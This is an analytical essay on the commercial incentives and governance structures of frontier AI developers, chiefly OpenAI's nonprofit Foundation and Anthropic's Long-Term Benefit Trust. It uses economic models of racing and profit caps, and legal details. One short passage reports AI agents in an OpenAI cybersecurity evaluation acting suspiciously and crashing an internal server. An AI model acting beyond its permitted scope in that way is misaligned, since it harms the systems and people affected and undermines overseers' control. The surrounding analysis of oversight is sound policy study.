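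Suppliers' interests are more durable. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) describes a deal in which Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic would buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity. Microsoft's sales would therefore be worth at least six times its investment, and it benefits when Anthropic trains and serves more models. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* put OpenAI's larger commitments at $1.4 trillion in December 2025, against projected revenue of $20 billion for that year.

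If a developer owes a bill whether or not it delays a launch, the bill doesn't change which option earns more, but it can mean that a delay leaves the company so short of cash that it has to accept whatever terms new investors offer. A developer can limit each supplier's influence by using several, as Anthropic does. This makes it harder for any one of them to shut the developer down, but they all still want it to grow.

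### Rewarding what is easy to measure

A developer can also neglect safety without anyone intending it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers whose employer can measure only some of their tasks.

Suppose a researcher enjoys working up to ten hours a day and doesn't mind how they are divided between product work, which brings in measurable revenue, and safety work, which nobody can measure. The company needs both, so a day's work is worth the product hours multiplied by the safety hours. On a fixed salary, the researcher follows instructions and spends five hours on each, which is worth 25. If the company adds a bonus for revenue, the researcher might work twelve hours, all on products, which is worth 12 × 0, or nothing. In this case the best contract is a fixed salary, even if the company can measure revenue perfectly.

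The effect is more gradual when people care about the unmeasured task. A researcher dividing ten hours between safety and product work might value the first hour of safety work at $100, the second at $90, and so on down to $10. With a bonus of $35 for each hour of product work, the researcher would spend seven hours on safety, and with a bonus of $65, four.

Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, ran a randomised trial of performance pay in 230 Pakistani schools. Test scores rose by similar amounts whether teachers' pay depended on those scores or on managers' evaluations, but pupils did worse on other outcomes when pay depended on the scores. A good manager can apparently notice work that a formula misses. This would help an AI developer only if its managers care about safety themselves.

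Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to divide the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest on a fixed salary. Frontier developers have separate safety teams but pay them partly in the same shares as everyone else. Ambition can have a similar effect even without shares. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) summarises another of Holmström's models, in which employees work hard because a good reputation will raise their future pay. An engineer who prevented an accident may have nothing to show the next employer, unlike one who launched a famous product.

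Shares are a better reward than a bonus based on this quarter's revenue, because the share price partly reflects accidents that investors expect to hurt the company later. The share price leaves out harm that falls entirely on other people.

### Racing

Competition can make a developer cut precautions even if it fears disaster. The best-known model of this is in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its system causes no disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's system is safe, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. If there is a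 disaster, every team gets 0.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1, so losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing just under 0.2, and would rather have a 20% chance of a safe win than lose. The leader can't stay ahead unless it cuts its own safety level to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. In general the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

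*safety = lead ÷ enmity*

Halving enmity to 0.5 would raise the leader's safety level to 0.6 and cut the chance of disaster to 40%. The paper finds that adding teams can also increase the danger. Its most surprising result is that giving teams information about capabilities can increase it too. Teams are most careful when they don't know any team's capability, including their own.

Later models change some of these conclusions. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues model developers that copy successful strategies over many rounds. When the prize can be reached soon, developers that ignore safety tend to win. When it is years away, their setbacks can outweigh what they gain by hurrying, and rules that always require caution can leave society worse off. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending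 between safety and performance. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually reduces the danger, but subsidising one that is only slightly more careful often increases it.

Competition can also reduce the profit a company gives up by behaving well. Suppose, in an example adapted from Hart and Zingales, that a company can produce 1 million units at $5 each if it is careless or $8 each if it is careful, and that carelessness does $4 million of harm. At a price of $10, care costs the company $3 million in profit. Shareholders who give harm half the weight of profit count it as $2 million, so they vote to be careless. If competition pushes the price down to $6, careless production earns $1 million and careful production loses money. The same shareholders would then rather close the company than do the harm, though staff and managers would probably resist.

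This works only if closing the company prevents the harm. If a careless rival takes over its customers, the same harm may still happen, or be worse. That case is more relevant to frontier AI because there are only a few developers, and it explains why a pledge to pause even if others don't is hard to keep. Any developer can argue that it is better placed to lead than the others, although they can't all be right.

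The main weakness of the early race model is its assumption that the winner takes everything. Several AI companies have held the lead at different times and earned large revenues even when they were behind. A company that expects another chance to lead next year has less reason to gamble this year, unless it believes that the next model will decide the race.

### Capping profits and giving them away

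OpenAI tried the most direct remedy, limiting what investors can earn. When it began raising private investment in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to its nonprofit.

A cap on investors' returns mainly discourages gambles. Suppose a cautious plan is certain to return 60 times an investor's money, while a reckless one has an even chance of returning 200 times or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan has the higher average return, at 100 times. A cap of 100 times lowers that average to 50, so the investor prefers the cautious plan. Below the cap, though, an extra dollar of profit is worth as much to investors as in any other company, so the cap did little to reduce everyday commercial pressure.

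OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring and gave investors and staff ordinary shares. It had argued that donations and capped investments couldn't pay for AGI, and that a cap made more sense when a single dominant developer seemed likely than when there were many strong ones. According to The Decoder, shares acquired seven years ago have risen more than a hundredfold, so the cap would probably have started to limit the earliest holders' returns by now. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. The nonprofit therefore gains whenever the company's value rises. But if OpenAI became extremely profitable, the nonprofit would get roughly a quarter of the gains, plus any shares it receives under a warrant. The old structure would have given it most of the gains.

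A windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a developer's advance promise to give away a rising share of any vast profits, for instance those above 1% of the world's economic output (more than $1 trillion a year). Ordinary profits would be unaffected. In the race model, the clause would reduce enmity because losers would share in the winner's success. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.6 would let a leader who is 0.3 ahead raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.5. The clause wouldn't reassure a developer that is racing because it thinks its rivals are careless.

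Anthropic has adopted something similar. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund will start with 5% of the company's shares and receive another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline when it announced the fund in October 2026, and its board can decide whether to contribute the additional shares. Anthropic also owns the fund outright and can decide where the money goes, so a rival has little reason to count on any of it.

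Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), citing the company's filing, reports that the pledges are not legally binding and that the founders can withdraw them. About half the staff take part in a scheme in which Anthropic matches their equity donations, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

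A founder who keeps the pledge still has reasons to want a higher share price. The founder keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar and gives the other 80 to causes they believe in. Someone who would feel greedy pursuing another billion dollars for themselves may feel a duty to pursue it for global health. The donations can do a great deal of good, but the pledge may not make founders more willing to delay a launch.

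### Paying for safety, or for harm

A developer could reward safety directly. The Harvard Law Review article suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and avoids accidents over, say, three years, and fewer if it doesn't. It warns that some dangers may appear only after staff have received their shares, and that whoever measures safety would have great power over everyone's pay. The timing problem has become less serious now that developers expect AI agents to start building their own successors in 2027 or 2028. The measurement problem remains, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that larger rewards would make it worse, because staff would concentrate on the dangers that count towards the score. They would also have a reason not to report accidents.

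Making senior people hold their shares for years may be better, because they would bear later losses without anyone having to score safety. Anthropic's founders can't sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Such restrictions are common after a stock market listing, and a year is short for this purpose.

The article also discusses bonds that a company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. If a company borrowed $10 billion this way, failing to meet those goals would cost its shareholders $10 billion. But lenders would have to be willing to lose all their money if the company succeeded, and few people with billions to lend want that.

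Liability is potentially stronger because it makes the developer pay for harm to outsiders. In the dangerous-valley example, the developer bore only a quarter of the possible loss, so it accepted far more risk than society's limit of 7.5%. If it bore the full loss of 200, with a gain of 10, it would launch only if the risk was below 5%. That is slightly too cautious because the developer doesn't receive the users' benefit. If it bore about 133 of the loss, its limit would match society's.

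The bigger problem is that a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth, or leave nobody able to collect damages. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents if the conduct that caused them also risked an uninsurable disaster. The developer would pay for the risk before the disaster happened. This depends on a smaller accident happening first, and on courts estimating the probability of an unprecedented disaster.

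Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, but it can weaken developers' incentive to be careful. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that fully insured people may become careless, which is why insurers make customers pay part of each loss. An AI insurer would also need to inspect developers and charge careless ones more, but it would have almost no past catastrophes on which to base its prices.

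### Do customers already pay for safety?

Some people think that the conflict between profit and safety is exaggerated. Businesses give AI agents access to their code, accounts and customer records, and they will stop if the agents leak secrets or delete files. To these customers, an agent that deceives its user is a defective product. A serious accident could also destroy much of a developer's market value, which gives shareholders a selfish reason to want caution. Competition can help too. After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and paused work on advertising and shopping tools to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personalised. And the market has hardly punished Anthropic for its reputation for safety, since investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, compared with $852 billion for OpenAI in August. (That may say more about its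 products than about its caution.)

This argument is convincing when customers suffer the harm and notice it, but much less so when the victims are strangers or the customer wants the harmful output. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Boston 25 News that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have become far more cautious about dangerous questions. But she wondered whether the companies would rethink those guardrails as they face more competition, including from open-source Chinese models that will probably answer anything.

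The argument also fails for the largest disasters. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so if an accident is bad enough to ruin the company, one ten times worse would cost them nothing more. A developer guided only by profit would therefore work hard to prevent everyday failures but spend too little on preventing rare catastrophes, and its customers might not complain.

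## OpenAI and control by a nonprofit

One remedy for these commercial pressures is to give control to people who don't answer to investors. OpenAI has tried this longer than any other frontier developer. A nonprofit has controlled it since 2015, under three structures. The nonprofit's board is a mission guardian, meaning a body that investors don't choose and that can override them to serve the organisation's stated purpose.

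### Three structures

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. It had no stockholders, so the directors chose new directors, and a majority of them could remove any director. They owed their duties to the charitable mission. If they neglected it, the people best placed to sue were the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it operated.

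OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion, but only $133 million had arrived by 2021. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that offered investors capped returns. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and the subsidiary's managers owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft became the largest investor, but investors had no vote on directors. OpenAI's rules also required a majority of the board to own no part of the subsidiary.

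The board also had the unusual power to declare that OpenAI had built AGI, which would limit Microsoft's rights to the technology. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm any such declaration, and in April 2026 they dropped the AGI clause.

The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary, but the nonprofit otherwise became very small. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting, cautioned that tax filings are a poor guide to whether OpenAI serves its mission, because its products may or may not serve humanity.

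In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and compensate it with shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for a different plan, and the restructuring of October 2025 kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. By late 2026 the Foundation's share had fallen to about 22.5% and Microsoft's to 23.3%.

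The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It could sell nearly all its other shares and still choose the whole board.

| Structure | Who chooses the directors | To whom they owe their duties | Who can sue if they neglect the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015–2019 | The board itself | The mission | Mainly attorneys general |
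| Nonprofit with a capped-profit subsidiary, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's board, which also chooses its own members | The mission, ahead of investors | Mainly attorneys general |
| Foundation with a public benefit corporation, since 2025 | The Foundation's board, which also chooses its own members | At the Foundation, the mission. At the company, the mission alone on safety and security, and otherwise a balance with stockholders and others affected | Attorneys general, over the Foundation's duties. Large enough stockholders, over the company's |

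In 2025 the mission therefore lost priority mainly in everyday business decisions. Until then it had come first in all of them, at least on paper, but it now comes first only on safety and security.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board used its greatest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. Three directors had left earlier that year, which reduced the board from nine members to six and made four votes a majority. Four directors wanted Altman out: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a researcher on technology policy. Under the bylaws, a majority could act by written consent, without holding a formal meeting or warning the director concerned.

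Staff and investors had no legal power to reverse this decision, but they could make it ruinous for OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. Investors lobbied for Altman's return, and a planned sale of staff shares, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, was in doubt. On 20 November Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. That day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and apologised for his part in the dismissal.

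Microsoft's offer was probably decisive because it made the staff's threat to resign believable. They could keep working together under the same leaders, at the company whose computers they already used. The offer also created a dilemma even for directors who cared only about the mission. If they held out, the nonprofit might keep legal control of a company with hardly any researchers while the same people built AGI for a conventional corporation, which could serve the mission worse than giving in.

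Altman returned on 22 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. Investors had reportedly put him on a list of possible replacements. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not release a written report. Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors.

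Some people conclude from these events that the guardians were powerless. The right to dismiss the chief executive gives them little power if the staff, money and computers can all go elsewhere. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

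Others think the board had real power and used it badly. It told Altman five to ten minutes beforehand and gave Microsoft little notice. Its public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and the first, Mira Murati, soon tried to rehire Altman.

The directors could have told people much more. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had misinformed it about safety processes. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and other documents at the board's request. Most of the staff who signed the letter had not seen this evidence. Some might have judged the dismissal differently if they had, though others would still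 have worried about their shares.

Both explanations seem partly right. Better preparation would probably have won the board better terms, but it would not have removed Microsoft's offer or the employees' interest in the share sale. The board did have some power, since Altman lost his board seat for four months and faced an investigation. Dismissal is an extreme measure, however, and a guardian might still be able to delay a single model even if it cannot remove a popular founder.

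### What the attorneys general obtained

The October 2025 conditions rely on such narrower powers. They appear in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General and in a similar list from the Delaware Department of Justice. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, although Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the Foundation's right to remove them is not exclusive. If someone else removed a director, only the Foundation could fill the seat.

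The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it sells itself or its main assets, gives any other shares a vote on directors, or amends its certificate or bylaws in ways that would particularly harm the Class N shares. These rules protect the nonprofit from the company but protect it less from its own board, which may decide to give up the Class N shares. California's attorney general would probably get advance notice of this and could sue.

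The strongest powers belong to the Safety and Security Committee, which must remain a committee of the Foundation. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but may observe all of the company's board meetings and must receive the same information as the directors.

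To do this work, the Foundation may call on the company's staff, research and models free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. This right is valuable because a company can often delay an overseer that has to ask for information.

Other conditions let outsiders check on the arrangement. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission committee twice a year. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine major changes, and can take disputes to a court in San Francisco.

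The conditions do much less to separate the overseers from the people they oversee, since they require only two of the Foundation's directors to stay off the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the restructuring, counts eleven directors at the Foundation, nine of whom also direct the company. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This defence has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards will know more about the business. But those nine also have to supervise decisions they made as directors of the company.

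A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. According to the campaigners, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the restructuring. Altman and D'Angelo sit on the board. Shares in a supplier can bias a director towards growth just as shares in OpenAI would.

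The Foundation itself has a large financial stake in the company. Not For Private Gain puts that stake at nearly $200 billion, and in March 2026 the Foundation pledged to give away at least $1 billion over the following year. If halting an important model cut the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion, ten times the minimum it pledged. The company's directors must ignore that loss when they decide safety questions. But a director could sincerely believe that $10 billion for medical research serves the mission better than a delay, and a rule against considering profit would be hard to enforce against someone who believed that.

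### How the Foundation has used its powers

The best evidence comes from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who testified in court in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. Kolter said that the company had not resisted.

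This testimony counts against the view that the nonprofit's control is illusory. Its weight depends on which models the committee delayed, for how long and why, none of which OpenAI has disclosed. A long delay to a model that the company urgently needed to sell would be stronger evidence of control than a week's delay to a minor one.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raised doubts about what OpenAI tells the committee. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations but advised that it did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about these safety and security decisions at the time, although OpenAI has said that the committee oversaw the later investigation.

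Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial as Kolter that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description leaves little room for the Foundation's most important job, which is to oversee the company. Even with strong legal powers, part-time directors without staff must rely mostly on what the company tells them.

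In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, would join the boards of both the Foundation and the OpenAI company. Nubank and BNY are OpenAI customers. By contrast, Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September, is an AI alignment researcher who has advised the US government. Because he is only a non-voting observer at the company, his appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

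In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that there was a meaningful risk of irreversibly losing control over AI very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. *OpenAI Report Card* called his appointment the bare minimum, made about six weeks before the deadline. It is right about the numbers. But a company that only wanted a compliant director would probably not have chosen him, and a single expert can greatly improve a small committee by asking better questions.

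A stock market listing would put more pressure on the Foundation. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year because of concerns about AI safety, as Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*. By early December OpenAI planned to list in 2027 but had set no date. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), citing the American press, adds that OpenAI had raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Brockman had told staff that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months.

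New stockholders would get no vote on directors unless the Foundation agreed. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this right and the safety committee's contract would both remain in force after a listing. The danger is that OpenAI will need money so badly that investors can demand a change in control in return for funding. The same reports forecast that it would use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. The Foundation could refuse the investors' terms, but nine of its directors would also be responsible for finding the money elsewhere.

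### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who gave money to OpenAI in its early years and left its board in 2018, tried to enforce the mission in court. He claimed that Altman and others had betrayed it in pursuit of profit. In April 2026 he asked the court to undo the restructuring. The case went to trial in California before an advisory jury, whose findings a judge may accept or reject. In May the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. The judge accepted that finding, so Musk lost without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

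Deadlines for suing are useful because memories fade and people need to know that old decisions will stand. But they suit a sudden breach better than gradual drift. OpenAI moved away from its original form over many years, through a subsidiary, a series of investments and then a new legal structure. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had little harm to point to, but one who waits until the harm is obvious may be too late to challenge the early steps.

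The trial still produced useful information. Kolter's account of the delays and Taylor's description of the nonprofit both come from trial testimony, and OpenAI had not volunteered either. Private lawsuits can therefore help the public judge a developer even when the plaintiff loses.

### Who can enforce a charitable purpose

A person suing an organisation for breaking its promises needs standing, a legal right to bring the case, before a court will consider the claim. As with OpenAI, the people an ordinary charity is supposed to help usually cannot sue it. Donors often can't either, unless they attached legally binding conditions to their gifts. The law leaves most enforcement to attorneys general.

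Limiting who can sue is sensible because OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, and if each of them could sue, the company might face constant lawsuits. Some plaintiffs would also have mixed motives. Musk, for example, owns a competing AI developer and would have gained commercially from a ruling that disrupted OpenAI, whatever he believed about the mission.

Everyone else has to persuade an attorney general to act. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions". In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of its governance, according to the Economic Security Project. Bonta could decline such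 requests. The memorandum binds only the attorney general and OpenAI, so the petitioners probably could not enforce it themselves.

Attorneys general are also agents with interests of their own. OpenAI's first promise in the California memorandum is to keep its headquarters in the state, and the opening pages mention jobs and tax revenue. Those are reasonable concerns for an official whom Californians elect, but they have little to do with whether AGI benefits people in Nigeria or Indonesia. An attorney general who threatened to shut down much of OpenAI's business would also be threatening the state's economy.

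The two offices have still achieved more than any private plaintiff. Together they stopped OpenAI from ending the nonprofit's control and got the safety committee's powers in writing. California has also shown that it will go to court, although the lawsuit described in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) is based on public nuisance and unfair business practices.

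Even a willing attorney general would have to prove that OpenAI's directors broke the rule on safety decisions, which would require records of what they knew and why they decided as they did. OpenAI could make this easier by publishing the safety committee's contract and, after a suitable interval, the committee's reasons each time it requests a delay or decides not to.

States could also let more people sue without opening the courts to everyone. California already allows its attorney general to authorise a private party to bring some charity cases on the state's behalf. A group with money and expertise could pursue a case that the state's lawyers had no time for, and the attorney general could refuse permission to a competitor.

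## Anthropic's trust and the dispute over mission guardians

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has charitable assets to protect there. Its founders, who had left OpenAI, created their own mission guardian, a trust whose power over the board grew in stages. During OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reports that he told them all it couldn't. He had some grounds for confidence, since a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could overrule the trust. Critics doubt that the trust can restrain anyone because of the same rule.

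### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust was meant to give directors the right incentives when their decisions would have consequences far beyond the company.

The trust's power comes from a special share, called Class T. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before listing on the stock market, this share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. It pays nothing and generally gives the trust no vote on anything else. The trustees don't run the company or set its strategy, although the trust gets advance notice of some major decisions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance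 by lawyers who worked on the trust.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and trustees have since chosen their own successors. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. It has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis.

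Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. That seems a fair description of these three appointments. (Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024.) Someone who has run a central bank may be good at defending an institution's mandate under pressure. But trustees who can't judge a safety report themselves will depend heavily on the directors they choose.

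The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. This is an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on OpenAI's value. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* similarly describes the trust's role as governing rather than extracting profit, and contrasts this with OpenAI, which now earns money that its nonprofit can give away.

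It is harder to see who would act if the trustees neglected their job. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the lawyers' account on this point and notes that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. A vigilant trust would inconvenience most of them, so they have little reason to sue it for being too lax.

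Anthropic's listing made it much easier for shareholders to sue its directors for neglecting the public benefit. Shareholders of a listed company need only $2 million of stock to bring such a suit, which is roughly 24,000 shares at the offer price. Otherwise they would need 2% of the stock, worth about $30 billion. Some of the shareholders who can now sue will care about the mission, but many will probably want more profit.

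### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
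| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | General matters, including the other directors, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders own about 10% of Anthropic, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but the Class F share gives them a majority on general matters however many new shares the company sells. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can usually decide. If they can't form a majority, its votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning to buyers of Class A stock that they could not swing a vote "regardless of how they vote".

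Investors bought the stock anyway. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reports that trading began on 19 November after the company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. It was the largest stock market debut on record. The price was above the expected range of $70 to $78, and the shares closed 17% higher on the first day.

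Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. Reuters reports that Anthropic uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and corporate governance committee. She is also a founder, the board's chair, and the chief executive's sister. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the audit and pay committees have only independent directors.

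The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's long experience in a business where regulators can stop a product is useful for this role. But neither member is an AI researcher, so they may have trouble challenging the company's technical staff.

The founders' special voting power can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported before the filing that founders must keep a minimum number of shares to count towards the three. Once Anthropic takes back the Class F share, the board would divide into three groups of directors serving staggered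 three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust would keep its right to elect most of the board, and Mowshowitz expects that it would effectively run Anthropic from then on. The choice of trustees may therefore matter more in ten years than it does now.

### Who can overrule the trust

When the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) wrote in May, a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, though the full details were not public. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, they call the power to end the trust a "kill switch", while Anthropic prefers the term "failsafe".

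*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on an earlier version of the company's founding document, gives the thresholds. Holders of 85% of the voting power, excluding the trust's share and all non-voting stock, could act together. A smaller group could also act if it included enough of the founders' stock, half of the earliest series of preferred stock, and 75% of the voting power of the other preferred stock. Alphabet and Amazon together own about a fifth of Anthropic, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that their shares are non-voting. The two investors with the most obvious commercial interest in Anthropic's growth therefore couldn't use this power.

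The trust can still be overruled after the listing, but different people seem to hold that power. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. This fits Business Standard's earlier report that Anthropic planned to give employees a special class of stock to break ties on some issues. Outside investors have lost influence. In any vote where the founders' 50.1% counts, there can be no supermajority without them.

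This helps the trust in a dispute with Wall Street, because fund managers couldn't remove the trustees over a launch delay that the founders supported. But it weakens the trust in a dispute with the founders, who run the company it is supposed to oversee and need only the employees' support to overrule the trust.

### If the trustees wanted a new chief executive

Suppose the trustees lose confidence in Dario Amodei, but the other founders back him. The trustees cannot dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can only elect and remove directors. The trust fills at least four of the board's seven seats, enough to outvote the rest.

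The trustees would first put their case to those four directors, who owe their duties to the company and must judge for themselves. If two of them refused to dismiss Amodei, the trustees could remove those two and elect people more likely to agree. Once four directors voted to dismiss him, Amodei would stop being chief executive. He would probably remain a director, because the founders' share dominates elections for the other seats.

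The founders' 50.1% doesn't count in elections for the trust's directors, so they would need the employees' support to bring Amodei back. He has one of the seven founders' votes and his sister has another, so he would need two more for a majority, though some decisions require more than that. If the founders agreed and enough employees joined them, they could overrule the trust, and a new board could rehire him.

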